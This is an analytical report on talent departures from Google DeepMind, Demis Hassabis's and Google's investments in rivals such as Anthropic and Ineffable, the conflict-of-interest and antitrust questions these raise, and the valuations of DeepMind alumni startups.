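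Whether reform of non-compete clauses helps AI researchers will depend on the details. A government working paper of November 2025 offered several options, including a complete ban and a ban only for people below a certain salary. One suggested threshold was £125,140, according to Global Workplace Insider's *Government consults on major reform of non-compete clauses* (2025). Senior AI researchers probably earn well above that, so a ban for lower earners would not help them. Britain's competition authority favoured such a ban combined with a legal time limit for higher earners (CMA, 2026). The working paper had proposed a three-month limit, according to Mondaq's *The Competition and Markets Authority publishes response on reform of non-compete clauses*.

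A three-month limit would cut a year-long non-compete by three-quarters, but DeepMind could respond by lengthening notice periods. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, predicted that employers would make more use of garden leave, which DeepMind already uses. The government may try to prevent this. Lyon (2026), in *Burnham to clamp down on 'unfair' non-compete clauses*, expected its plan to cover long notice periods too. If it does, British start-ups, OpenAI and Anthropic will all be able to hire from DeepMind sooner.

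### Google's replies and the release of Gemini 4

Hassabis answered the critics on stage at the Cannes Lions festival in June. He told Semafor that Google had "by far the biggest and broadest research bench" in the industry and won its "fair share of the top talent". Zeki's figures partly support him, since DeepMind is still growing and gaining people in robotics and in machine learning for science. But Google could have a large staff and still be losing its best people.

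Albergotti, who reported the interview, argued that famous departures matter less than they seem to. In his view, the next breakthroughs are more likely to come from ten brilliant new graduates than from one executive who made big discoveries years ago. That may be true of new ideas, but it is less convincing for training a frontier model, which depends heavily on experience with earlier models. Shazeer was helping to lead that work when he left.

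Google's performance in the summer seemed to support the pessimists. It announced Gemini 3.5 Pro in May and promised to release it in June, but still had not done so in August. Micah Hill-Smith, whose company Artificial Analysis tests AI models, said at the time that Google's best released model ranked behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories. In October Google released Gemini 4 and again had one of the strongest public models.

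Neither event is much evidence of how the departures affected Google DeepMind. Three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on a failure to prioritise coding, and one traced that failure to the summer of 2025, long before Shazeer and Jumper left. If anything, the delays helped to cause the departures, because researchers were frustrated at being behind. Google had also begun training Gemini 4 by early August, so the model presumably benefited from work that the leavers had done. A model that Google develops mostly after the summer of 2026 will be a much better test.

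### Whether investing in leavers makes up for losing them

Google has invested in some of the companies that former DeepMind staff founded or joined. It owns shares in Ineffable and Discovery Loop, and has a much larger investment in Anthropic, the most common destination for departing staff. If these companies succeed, Google will receive part of the profit. It may also sell them computing power.

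A minority stake in a startup does not automatically give Google the right to use the startup's methods in its own products, and the startup can sell those methods to Google's competitors. Google also has no comparable stake in Meta or OpenAI, which together hired 35% of those who left.

The likely financial gains are small compared with the losses shareholders seemed to fear. For every trillion dollars Alphabet is worth, a 5% fall in its share price removes $50 billion, almost ten times Ineffable's valuation in April. Shareholders may have overreacted, but if they were even partly right about the damage, Ineffable would have to grow enormously before a small stake in it could compensate Google.

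Google has also tried bringing a founder back. Shazeer first left Google because he was frustrated by how slowly it released chatbots, and he co-founded Character.AI. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license that company's technology in a deal that brought him back, but he left again after about two years.

Google still has reason to invest in a startup when its founder has already decided to leave. Pichai wrote that Dean wanted to try something new, and Google was better off with shares in Discovery Loop than without them. But Google's support may make leaving easier for the next person, who can now hope to get Google's money and computing power too. Hassabis's personal investments do not offset Google's losses, because any profit goes to him. If he still holds his Anthropic shares, he stands to gain when a researcher who leaves Google DeepMind helps Anthropic succeed.

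## The view that rival AI companies are too closely tied

An executive who would profit from a competitor's success has a conflict of interest even if he never acts on it. Semafor treated the news about Hassabis and Anthropic as a sign of how concentrated power has become at the top of the AI industry. Critics have made similar complaints about Google, which owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing power.

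Hassabis's personal investments mainly raise questions about his loyalty to Google. Google's stakes, which belong to its shareholders, raise a different problem because they are large enough to affect how hard companies compete.

### Hassabis's own investments

Hassabis was backing start-ups within about three years of selling DeepMind. City AM's *It looks like DeepMind’s founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman* reported that he and Suleyman had invested in the London medical app Babylon Health, the online fashion shop Thread, and the Cambridge satellite-navigation company Focal Point Positioning. City AM attributed the investments to them jointly, so Hassabis may not have invested in all three.

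In 2017 he appears to have invested in Graphcore, a Bristol company that designed chips for AI. The evidence is a database entry, Tech.eu's *Demis Hassabis*, which lists him in Graphcore's €27 million Series B. It also lists Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's founders, as people who have invested alongside him. The profile contains only one other deal, and they were not among that deal's named backers, so they probably joined him in Graphcore. (The profile's total of €178 million is the size of both rounds, not the amount that Hassabis put in.)

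The other deal, Hassabis's investment in Entrepreneur First, is his best documented. The company raised $158 million in June 2022, and Tech.eu's *A who’s who of founders-turned-investors pump $158 million into London’s Entrepreneur First* named Hassabis and Suleyman among the investors. The Financial Times later reported the same holding.

The Financial Times is the only source for Hassabis's investments in Anthropic, Inflection AI and Ineffable Intelligence. It gave no dates, but Ineffable has existed only since November 2025, so he must have invested in it between then and the article's publication in May 2026, while he was chief executive of Google DeepMind.

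| Company | When Hassabis invested | Source | How certain it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babylon Health, Thread, Focal Point Positioning | After the 2014 sale | City AM | Unclear which founder backed which company |
| Graphcore | 2017 | Tech.eu | Likely, from a database entry |
| Anthropic | 2021 or later | Financial Times | Probable, from unnamed sources |
| Entrepreneurs First | June 2022 | Tech.eu, Financial Times | Almost certain |
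| Inflection AI | 2022 or later | Financial Times | Probable, though the newspaper gave no source |
| Ineffable Intelligence | November 2025 to May 2026 | Financial Times | Probable, though the newspaper gave no source |

The list is probably incomplete, because private investors rarely have to announce what they buy. But Hassabis's known investments have moved closer to his own work. Babylon and Thread used AI to sell other products and services, and Graphcore made hardware. Anthropic, Inflection and Ineffable all set out to build advanced AI systems, as Google DeepMind does.

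### Jeff Dean's investments while at Google

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist until August 2026, invested far more often. Goldman (2025), in *Jeff Dean, Google’s chief scientist, is quietly betting on the next wave*, counted 37 AI start-ups he had backed in two years. They included Perplexity, whose AI search service competes with Google Search. Dean also invested in the seed round of Harvey, a legal AI company on the Financial Times's list of DeepMind alumni companies.

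Goldman called Dean surprisingly independent for someone so senior and reported no objection from Google. If Google let Dean, its chief scientist, own shares in a challenger to its search engine, it apparently did not ban senior staff from investing in competitors. That makes it more likely that Google would have accepted Hassabis's investments too.

Dean's case differs from Hassabis's, however. Fortune published a list of Dean's investments in 2025, whereas Hassabis's stake in Anthropic was not publicly known until unnamed people told a newspaper. Hassabis also had more control than Dean over how Google competed with Anthropic, because he ran the laboratory that built Gemini.

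### What a small early stake can become

An invented example shows why Hassabis's Anthropic stake, whose size is unknown, could be valuable even if he paid little for it.

Suppose an angel invests $100,000 in a company at a post-money valuation of $1 billion. The angel receives 0.01% of the shares. The company then holds seven more funding rounds, and in each one the new investors receive 10% of the enlarged company. The angel keeps nine-tenths of the previous percentage each time:

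0.01% × 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.0048%

The Financial Times gave Anthropic's valuation as $900 billion in May. At that valuation, that stake would be worth about $43 million, or 430 times the original investment. Dilution cut the angel investor's percentage by about half, but the company's valuation rose 900-fold.

The actual investment in Anthropic by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, gives similar results. The Straits Times' *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt’s 1% Anthropic stake* (2026), a Bloomberg story that also relied on unnamed sources, reports that he put tens of millions of dollars into the 2021 Series A and now owns about 1% of the company. PitchBook put the valuation at $461 million when he invested. If Schmidt paid $20 million and has sold nothing, $100,000 invested on the same terms would have been worth about $48 million at Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion, or about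 $19 million if he paid $50 million.

Schmidt's stake also suggests that Anthropic's early investors were diluted more than the hypothetical angel investor. At a $461 million valuation, $20 million would have bought about 4%, and he now has about 1%. He may have sold some shares, but Anthropic also raised several very large rounds.

Few angel investments do this well. Babylon Health collapsed in 2023, and its shares became worthless. But a modest investment in 2021 could have become a large personal stake in a competitor five years later, without Hassabis buying another share.

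### Google's stake in Anthropic

Much more is known about Google's holding. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after an initial public offering at $83 a share. Anthropic (2026) listed Google among seven companies that bought non-voting shares at the same price in a private sale. In *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported that Google would own 13.4% of Anthropic after the offering. Google had paid about $33 billion for its 1.77 billion Anthropic shares, including $10 billion in the private sale, and they were worth about $147 billion at the offer price.

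At least part of that $10 billion was already committed. Google had previously promised Anthropic up to $40 billion, according to a Reuters list of investors, KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*. Zinner (2026) explained in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Anthropic could still request $20 billion from Google before the purchase, which reduced that amount to $10 billion. Anthropic got the cash from the purchase sooner and no longer had to meet conditions to receive it.

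Google owns a large share of Anthropic's future profits but has almost no say in how Anthropic is run. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, describes the Class N stock that Google and other business partners hold. These shares carry the same financial rights as ordinary ones but no vote, except where the law requires one. They generally become voting shares if Google sells them to an unconnected buyer.

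A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects four of the seven directors. Google's contract limits how much of Anthropic it may own. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), if the full number of shares in the private sale had taken Google over the limit, it would have received fewer shares and a loan note for the rest of its money. Fortune (2026) had earlier reported, from court documents, that Google owned about 14% and that its contract limited its stake.

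### What Anthropic pays Google

Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $121.3 billion on computing power from Google between April 2026 and July 2033, whether or not it uses all of it. The total is almost four times what Google has paid for its shares in Anthropic, and averages roughly $17 billion a year. Anthropic has a similar contract with Amazon worth at least $110 billion.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft also resell Claude to their cloud customers and keep a fee. These sales produced about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic told investors that the arrangements give the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", according to Lichtenberg. Anthropic also warned that the cloud companies might put their own computing needs first and use what they learn about Anthropic to compete with it.

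Google knows some things about Anthropic that other investors do not. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google could make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the public copies of the contracts, but Google presumably knows them.

However, Google may not have access to Anthropic's most valuable technical secrets. While Lina Khan was still chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), The Information reported that Google and Amazon could not see the weights of Anthropic's models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run a copy of the model. The report relied on two people familiar with the agreements, which have grown much larger since.

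### Google's stakes in the alumni companies

Google's relationship with Ineffable is similar but much smaller. On 16 June, less than two months after announcing the seed round in which Google invested, Ineffable chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power, according to *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). Some of the $1.1 billion Ineffable raised will therefore go to Google, one of its investors.

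Google owns shares in Ineffable and also earns money from the computing contract, so it can profit from such a deal even if Ineffable fails. Ineffable gets computing power from a supplier that already knows its founder. There is no public evidence that Google made its investment conditional on the contract.

Adshead (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* that Ineffable will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors. Because other cloud companies also rent out Nvidia hardware, Ineffable should find it easier to leave Google than a company that has built its software around Google's own chips would.

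Alphabet also has stakes in Isomorphic, Dean's Discovery Loop and, through its venture arm GV, Recursive Superintelligence. GV invests in many companies for profit, so its stake in Recursive is weaker evidence of a strategic alliance than Google's contracts with Anthropic.

### The case against these ties

If Hassabis still held his Anthropic shares while he ran Google DeepMind, he had a conflict of interest, because he was responsible for making Gemini better than Claude but would gain financially if Claude did well. He could have had many chances to favour Anthropic, for example by doing less to keep a researcher whom Anthropic wanted to hire, though nobody has reported that he did so.

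Hassabis's investment in Ineffable creates a different problem, because Google also invested in the company and supplies its computing power, and both could increase the value of his shares. An executive in that position should not take part in his employer's decision to invest. The public record does not show whether Hassabis took part. The same question applies to Google's investments in Anthropic if he already owned Anthropic shares when Google made them.

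Confidential information could also pass in either direction. Some angel investors receive regular updates from the companies they back, so Hassabis might have learned about a competitor's progress. As head of Google DeepMind, he knew Google's plans, and perhaps how much computing power Anthropic was renting from Google. Even in a casual conversation, he or a founder he had backed could have revealed something useful to the other.

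The concern about competition applies mainly to Google, whose 13.4% stake in Anthropic makes it slightly less worthwhile to win a customer from Anthropic. Suppose the customer is worth $1 million in profit to whichever company serves it. Google gains $1 million by winning the customer, but its share of Anthropic's lost profit is $134,000, so it is only $866,000 better off.

Google also loses reselling fees if the customer had bought Claude through Google Cloud. But Anthropic must pay its $121.3 billion minimum no matter how few customers it has, so Google has less reason to protect Anthropic's sales than if the payments depended on them.

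Khan opened an FTC inquiry into such partnerships in January 2024. The agency wanted to know whether they "enable dominant firms to exert undue influence or gain privileged access", she said (Fortune, 2024). Lichtenberg reports that in November 2026, after seeing the stakes set out in Anthropic's filings, she told Axios that they create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

Anthropic acknowledged to investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that it might not be able to foresee or reduce all the resulting conflicts. Companies selling shares have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of, so the warning does not show that Google has harmed Anthropic.

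Critics also object that a few people have ties to several competing companies. Hassabis seems to have invested in Graphcore alongside two founders of OpenAI. His DeepMind co-founder Suleyman now runs Microsoft's AI business, and Microsoft bought Anthropic shares in the same private sale as Google. Schmidt has invested in Anthropic and in Mistral, Reflection AI and AMI Labs, three of the alumni companies that the Financial Times named. Semafor described a "new AI aristocracy" and characterized even Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman as a family quarrel within it.

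That lawsuit suggests that friendships and shared investments do not necessarily prevent competition. Anthropic has become the most common destination for staff who leave Google DeepMind, even though Google owns a stake in it. There is less evidence about prices or access to computing power, where Google has more ways to influence Anthropic.

### How defenders can reply

Defenders can point out that a small shareholder like Hassabis has no control over Anthropic. Even Google, which owns 13.4% of the company, cannot vote on who sits on the board.

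This is a good answer to the claim that Hassabis or Google controls Anthropic, but not to the concern about divided loyalty, because an investor profits from a rise in the share price whether or not the shares carry votes. Google's contracts also matter more than its votes. Zinner noted that suppliers have rights over when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it does not pay rent, though he found no proof that any supplier had used these rights to pressure it.

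Anthropic's voting structure also gives critics of concentrated power a new objection. It protects the company from its large investors by giving most of the control to seven founders and a trust with five trustee seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

Another reply is that founders want investors like Hassabis and Dean. Dylan Reid, a partner at a venture firm that has invested alongside Dean, told Goldman that having Dean as a shareholder "helps for sure", because it shows that an expert has examined the company. An expert can also give technical advice that an ordinary investor cannot. If technology companies stopped senior researchers from investing in startups, founders would lose some of their best-informed investors.

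But helping a start-up can harm its investor's employer. Hassabis's support might reassure a DeepMind researcher who is thinking of joining Ineffable, which has hired several of the lab's veterans. Google may accept this because it also invested in Ineffable. It would have less reason to accept Hassabis making Anthropic more attractive to Google's staff.

Employers can also manage such conflicts without banning the investments. An employee can disclose a holding, get permission to keep it and stay out of any decision that affects the start-up. The employer can withhold relevant information from the employee, who can agree not to receive the start-up's private reports.

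Withdrawing from decisions that affect an investment works well for someone with a narrow job, such as a robotics researcher who owns shares in a drug company. It would have worked badly for Hassabis's Anthropic stake. Anthropic competes with most of what Google DeepMind builds, so he could hardly have run the laboratory if he had withdrawn from every decision that affected Anthropic. Selling the shares would have been a much better solution.

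The problem is smaller now that Hassabis no longer runs the laboratory. He stayed with the company (Bonk, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*). As Alphabet's chief scientist, he may still advise on strategy, but he can more easily stay out of individual decisions about Anthropic.

### Google's rules for its employees

Alphabet tells employees in its code of conduct to avoid conflicts of interest and anything that reasonably looks like one. Google, in its own more detailed code, does not ban personal investments in competitors or business partners, but tells employees to avoid those that might lead them, or appear to lead them, to harm Google.

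Google asks employees who invest in another company to consider how much its business overlaps with their work, how large the investment is relative to their wealth, what percentage they own and whether they have any control. By 2023, Hassabis's work overlapped almost completely with Anthropic's, but he probably owned a very small percentage of the company and had no control over it. The size of his stake relative to his wealth is not public.

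Hassabis's shares in Anthropic could have become much more significant to him after he bought them. A $100,000 investment is minor for someone who has sold a company to Google, but a holding worth tens of millions of dollars might not be. Google would have needed to review the investment again as Anthropic grew, especially after the 2023 merger put Hassabis in charge of Google's competing models. Google's code does not require it to publish such reviews, so he may have followed every rule without the public knowing.

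### Competition law in the United States and Britain

Section 8 of the Clayton Act of 1914, a US antitrust law, generally bars the same person from being a director or officer of two competing corporations, an arrangement called an interlocking directorate. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, left Apple's board in 2009 while the FTC was investigating whether he could serve at both companies. The rule would matter if Hassabis had a seat on Anthropic's board, but it does not apply to someone who only owns shares.

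Section 7 of the same law covers purchases of a competitor's shares that may substantially reduce competition. It sets no minimum stake. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company Du Pont over a 23% stake in General Motors that it had bought about four decades earlier. But section 7 exempts shares that a buyer holds only as an investment and does not use to reduce competition. Hassabis's stake would almost certainly be too small and passive to violate the section.

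Google's stake is a more plausible target, though its lack of votes makes a case harder to bring. Companies must usually notify the American authorities before buying a large number of voting shares in another company, but generally not before buying non-voting shares. Regulators may therefore learn about such a purchase only when it becomes public.

In November 2024, after winning a case over Google's search monopoly, the US Justice Department asked a judge to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. It dropped that request in March 2025 and asked instead for advance notice of future AI investments.

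The FTC finished its own inquiry without taking anyone to court. It released a report on three partnerships on the last working day of Khan's term in January 2025, according to Sherwood News' *FTC report scrutinizes OpenAI’s and Anthropic’s partnerships with cloud giants*. The report raised concerns about access to computing power and sensitive information, but the FTC had used its authority to study an industry, which does not by itself lead to penalties. The inquiry examined deals between companies, so it would not have covered an executive's private shares.

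Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in November 2024 that it could not investigate Google's partnership with Anthropic as a merger, because Google had not gained "material influence" over Anthropic. An investor can have material influence with much less than half the votes, for instance if other shareholders usually follow its advice. But the CMA found too little evidence that Google could steer Anthropic's policy through its shares or its computing contracts.

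Google's defenders can fairly cite this decision, but it is old. At the time, Google had committed roughly $2 billion to Anthropic, compared with up to $40 billion in 2026, and Anthropic had not yet made its $121.3 billion spending commitment. Google's non-voting shares still give it no direct control, but Anthropic may find it hard to ignore the wishes of a supplier it depends on for that much computing power. The CMA might therefore reach a different conclusion if it examined the newer agreements.

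The CMA was also deciding whether one company could influence another, a question that did not cover Hassabis's personal finances. If he was a director of one of Google's British companies, the Companies Act 2006 required him to avoid conflicts of interest unless his fellow directors approved them, which they could have done privately.

Insider-trading law has become more relevant since Anthropic went public. If Hassabis still owns shares, he may be able to sell them on Nasdaq once any restrictions on early investors end. He could not legally trade on important confidential information he learned at Google, such as a planned change to Anthropic's computing supply.

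### What Hassabis and the companies have disclosed

Hassabis, Google and Anthropic do not appear to have commented publicly on his Anthropic stake since May. Anthropic declined to comment on Schmidt's much larger holding.

Anthropic's share sale produced hundreds of pages of information about its owners but did not settle whether Hassabis is one of them. On the day Anthropic filed publicly, Reuters published a list of key investors that included Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn but not Hassabis, though such lists usually leave out small investors.

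Existing shareholders sold 23.6 million shares, worth almost $2 billion, in the offering. Anthropic did not name them when it announced that the sale had closed. American companies must identify sellers in the prospectus, but they can usually group those with very small holdings without naming them. Hassabis could therefore have sold shares without being named.

Anthropic's earlier records are even less useful because it is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware does not publish lists of shareholders. A private company there gives the state the names of its directors and an officer, but not its share register. Journalists had to rely on unnamed sources even for Schmidt's stake, which was worth nearly $10 billion at the May valuation.

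Britain publishes much more, since private companies file their shareholders' names and holdings with Companies House, the national register, and anyone can read the filings online for free. These records could confirm whether Hassabis owned shares in the British companies he is said to have backed. However, an investor can hold shares through another company or a nominee, whose name appears on the register instead. When a company issues new shares, it must report the number and price soon afterwards, but it does not have to name the buyers at that point.

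A new company normally names its shareholders in its first confirmation statement, which it must file within 14 days of the end of its first year. Ineffable's statement is due by mid-December 2026. If its investors own shares in the British company directly, the statement should show whether Hassabis is one of them and how many shares he has.

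## The view that investors are paying for reputations

Sceptics think investors are paying for the founders' reputations, at prices only an extraordinary business could justify. Many of the newest alumni companies have no revenue or product. An endorsement from someone like Hassabis or Dean helps a start-up most when investors have little else to judge it by.

In September 2026, former DeepMind researchers who had worked on Genie, a system that generates interactive virtual worlds, were in talks to raise up to $700 million for a new company called Emulate, according to *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026).

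### The sceptics' case

In November 2025, Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* argued that famous founders would struggle even after raising billions, because competing at the frontier takes enormous computing power, access to data and a tolerance for prolonged losses. Google, Microsoft and Meta can cover those losses from their other businesses, but a start-up has to keep raising money from investors. Axios put the cost of training one frontier-sized model at hundreds of millions of dollars and thought it could soon approach $1 billion. It suggested that the large companies might buy promising start-ups that ran short of money.

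Most of the founders Axios discussed had come from OpenAI, not DeepMind. But it also discussed Yann LeCun, who was leaving Meta. His new company became AMI Labs, which the Financial Times lists among DeepMind alumni companies.

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who used to run the Allen Institute for AI, made the argument in more detail in *The Virgin Unicorns*. "Investors are pricing CVs, not products," he wrote. He listed twelve AI labs that had become unicorns, or private companies worth more than $1 billion, without a commercial product. Together they had raised about $30 billion, at a combined valuation of about $127 billion. DeepMind alumni were central to four of them: Ineffable, Reflection AI, Recursive Superintelligence and the similarly named Ricursive Intelligence.

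Etzioni gave examples of celebrated founders who raised fortunes before they had a product and then failed. Magic Leap, a maker of augmented-reality headsets, raised $3.5 billion over nine years and released a flop. Quibi, a video service, raised $1.75 billion and lasted six months. But he chose these companies because they failed, so they can't show how often such companies fail.

Etzioni's comparison with biotechnology is more useful. A new drug company also spends years on research before it can sell anything, and it usually fails. But biotech investors tend to release money in stages, as the science succeeds, whereas he found that AI investors provide one large sum at the start.

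The venture firm Leonis Capital made a similar point in a report that Sina Finance (2026) published in Chinese. The firm counted $94.3 billion invested since 2024 in 119 "neolabs", the press's word for young companies that put research ahead of products. Most had no revenue. Biotech investors can use clinical trials as agreed points for repricing a company, but investors in neolabs see only occasional signs of progress. Leonis compared the pricing of neolabs to an auction of researchers leaving large companies, in which strong demand in one round becomes a reason to charge more in the next.

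McIntyre (2026), in *Billion-Dollar AI Unicorns With No Revenue or Products*, thought that valuations like these could be evidence of a bubble.

### How Ineffable reached $5.1 billion

An investor who heard David Silver's half-hour pitch for Ineffable told Forbes that Silver had no slides and no written proposal. The investor's firm was unconvinced, but others supplied the $1.1 billion. The Chinese site Huxiu republished the Forbes article as *分批次融资模式让AI初创公司估值虚高，员工期权价值受损* (2026).

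Company filings show that Ineffable sold shares in two batches. Sequoia and others first invested $11 million at a pre-money valuation of about $55 million. Roughly a month later, investors put in $1.1 billion at a pre-money valuation of $4.0 billion. Forbes reported that the share price rose more than 70-fold, which is the ratio of the two pre-money valuations. The increase was closer to 60-fold after accounting for the new shares issued in the first batch.

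Investors first paid $11 million for a sixth of Ineffable, and a month later those shares were worth about $670 million on paper. A month is too short for research results to explain much of the difference. Across both batches of shares, investors paid about $1.11 billion for roughly 35% of the company, which implies a valuation of about $3.2 billion rather than the $5.1 billion in the headlines.

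The higher valuation can hurt new employees. Forbes reported that people who join after the announcement get share options priced closer to the headline valuation, so they have less to gain if the company succeeds. Brendan Foody, chief executive of the AI company Mercor, called the practice a Sequoia scam. Shaun Maguire, a partner at Sequoia, said the accusation was unfair because later investors had freely offered far more than the early ones were willing to pay.

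Some of those later investors had reasons to pay that had little to do with Silver's reputation. Technology companies are less sensitive to price because an investment can also bring them sales of chips or cloud computing. The chipmaker Nvidia had invested in nine of the twelve labs on Etzioni's list.

### The investors' case

Investors can reply that a founder's record is the best evidence available. Few people have trained a frontier AI system, and much of what they know about data, hardware and failed experiments is unpublished. DeepMind is one of the few places where they could have learned it. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* counted more than 40 neolab founders from DeepMind, more than from the other three frontier labs combined.

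This argument depends on how much of a laboratory's ability leaves with one person. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, but he had a strong team and Google's computers. Investors can't easily tell how much of that success he can repeat without that team and those computers.

A second argument is that the money has to come before the results. Radical Ventures estimated that computing power typically takes well over half of a neolab's spending, and said that guaranteed multi-year access to it had become harder to get than capital. A founder who raised only $20 million might never be able to test an idea at the scale where it is supposed to work. *The Neolab Wild West* (Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues, 2026) reports that neolabs usually raise $50 million to $500 million before they have any revenue. Their investors must be prepared to wait five to seven years for a commercial signal.

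Success can then come much faster than in biotech. Leonis noted that an AI lab can turn a breakthrough into paying customers within months. By Etzioni's account, OpenAI spent seven years without a popular consumer product, then went from almost no revenue to more than $10 billion in the three years after it launched ChatGPT. He conceded that in 2022 Anthropic had also looked like one of his twelve labs.

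Both venture firms have a financial interest in this argument. Joshi and colleagues work for NEA, which owns part of CuspAI. Radical led the seed round for Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, a news feed that cited the Financial Times. Both articles end by inviting founders to get in touch.

Even so, neither firm expects most neolabs to become another Anthropic. In Radical's middle scenario, a larger company absorbs a lab's people and technology, sometimes in a deal that leaves little for the investors. Joshi and colleagues calculated that four general-purpose labs accounted for 93.6% of the private value of all AI research labs, and preferred companies that specialise in a field such as drug design or materials.

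### How one success can repay nine failures

Investors accept so many failures because one large success can make up for them. Suppose a fund invests $1 billion, split equally among ten companies, and nine of them return nothing. The fund breaks even if the tenth returns $1 billion, ten times what the fund put into it, and makes a profit only if it returns more.

Dilution makes this harder. If later rounds halve the fund's percentage of the successful company, the company's valuation has to rise more than 20-fold:

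- from $500 million to more than $10 billion, or
- from $5 billion to more than $100 billion

An investor could therefore think Silver as likely to succeed as anyone and still refuse to pay $5 billion.

The fund also can't count on having a winner. If each company had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, a fund with ten of them would have no winner about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). In practice the companies' chances are linked because they need the same chips and many of the same investors, so several could fail together if the AI boom ended.

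Etzioni applied this reasoning to his twelve labs. Early-stage investors aim for about ten times their money, so if eleven labs returned nothing, the twelfth would have to be worth around $1.3 trillion. Anthropic came close to that in November, when its offer price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion.

But Anthropic's valuation in its 2021 round was less than a tenth of Ineffable's headline valuation. If Ineffable became as valuable as Anthropic, its seed investors would still make a great deal of money, but a much smaller multiple of their investment than Anthropic's 2021 investors. Fortune's *The oxymoron of Mira Murati’s reported $2 billion seed round* (2025) made a similar point about large first rounds, noting that higher valuations require bigger sales or flotations later, and that most hopes for these had not been met in recent years.

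### How four older alumni companies have done

Some alumni companies have existed long enough to have a business record.

| Company | Main products | Latest known valuation | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI | Pi, a chatbot | $4 billion (June 2023) | Unknown |
| Mistral | AI models, business software, computing power | Over €21 billion (September 2026) | Not given with its latest round |
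| Harvey | AI software for lawyers | About $15.5 billion (September 2026) | Over $400 million |
| Reflection AI | Beam, a language model | $25 billion (April 2026) | Unknown |

Mustafa Suleyman founded Inflection AI in 2022 with Karén Simonyan, another former DeepMind researcher, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. In June 2023 it announced a $1.3 billion round led by Microsoft and Nvidia, according to *DeepMind's Offspring Proliferate*. It raised about $1.5 billion in all. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the staff, and licensed Inflection's technology. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, so the investors got some money back but lost the people they had backed.

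The outcome was close to Radical's middle scenario. It also showed a risk in paying for reputations, because investors cannot stop a company's founders from leaving, even if they own its shares and patents.

Arthur Mensch, a former DeepMind scientist, co-founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. The company raised $113 million four weeks later, when investors had little to judge except the founders. By September 2026 it was working with more than 125 large companies, including Airbus and HSBC, according to Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*.

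Mistral has had some of the trouble that Axios predicted for famous founders. *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, concluded that Mistral had lost ground to American and Chinese rivals because it lacked money and computing power. But the article also found that the company was growing financially by specialising in European digital sovereignty, which appeals to customers who do not want to depend on foreign technology.

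Mistral announced its Large 4 model in October. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026) reports that in Mistral's own early results, the model competed with Chinese open models on several tasks but did not match the best American systems.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, reported that Mistral's valuation had nearly doubled in a year, from €11.7 billion. The new figure includes the €3 billion that investors had just paid in, without which Mistral was valued at about €18 billion. If the earlier figure also included the cash raised in that round, the value of the existing company rose by about 54%. Mistral announced no revenue or profit with the new round, so its announcement does not show whether the business grew as quickly.

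Gabriel Pereyra, a former DeepMind researcher, founded Harvey with the lawyer Winston Weinberg in 2022. Harvey was valued at $15.5 billion in a $550 million funding round, according to *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026), or at $15.6 billion, according to *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026). Ambrogi reports that Weinberg said in September 2026 that the company had more than 3,000 customers and over $400 million in annual recurring revenue. Annual recurring revenue is what current subscriptions would bring in over a year, and does not show whether a company makes a profit.

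Colliander (2026) calculated in *AI-bolaget som tar över advokatjobben värderas till 140 miljarder* that the investors paid about 39 times Harvey's yearly revenue. Joshi and colleagues reported that the most highly valued tenth of software companies traded at 15 to 18 times their expected revenue for the next twelve months. Harvey would have to double its revenue within a year for the price to be about 19 times revenue on that measure.

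Colliander also wrote that valuations in legal AI were rising faster than revenue, but that was not true of Harvey over the summer. In August it was already discussing a valuation of $15.5 billion, on annualised revenue of $350 million, according to Dina (2026), in *Harvey raises at a $15.5bn valuation*. That was about 44 times revenue, and the multiple had fallen slightly by September.

Harvey is a commercial success, but it does little to justify billion-dollar seed rounds for research laboratories. It sells an application built largely on other companies' models, so it could find customers without first training its own frontier model.

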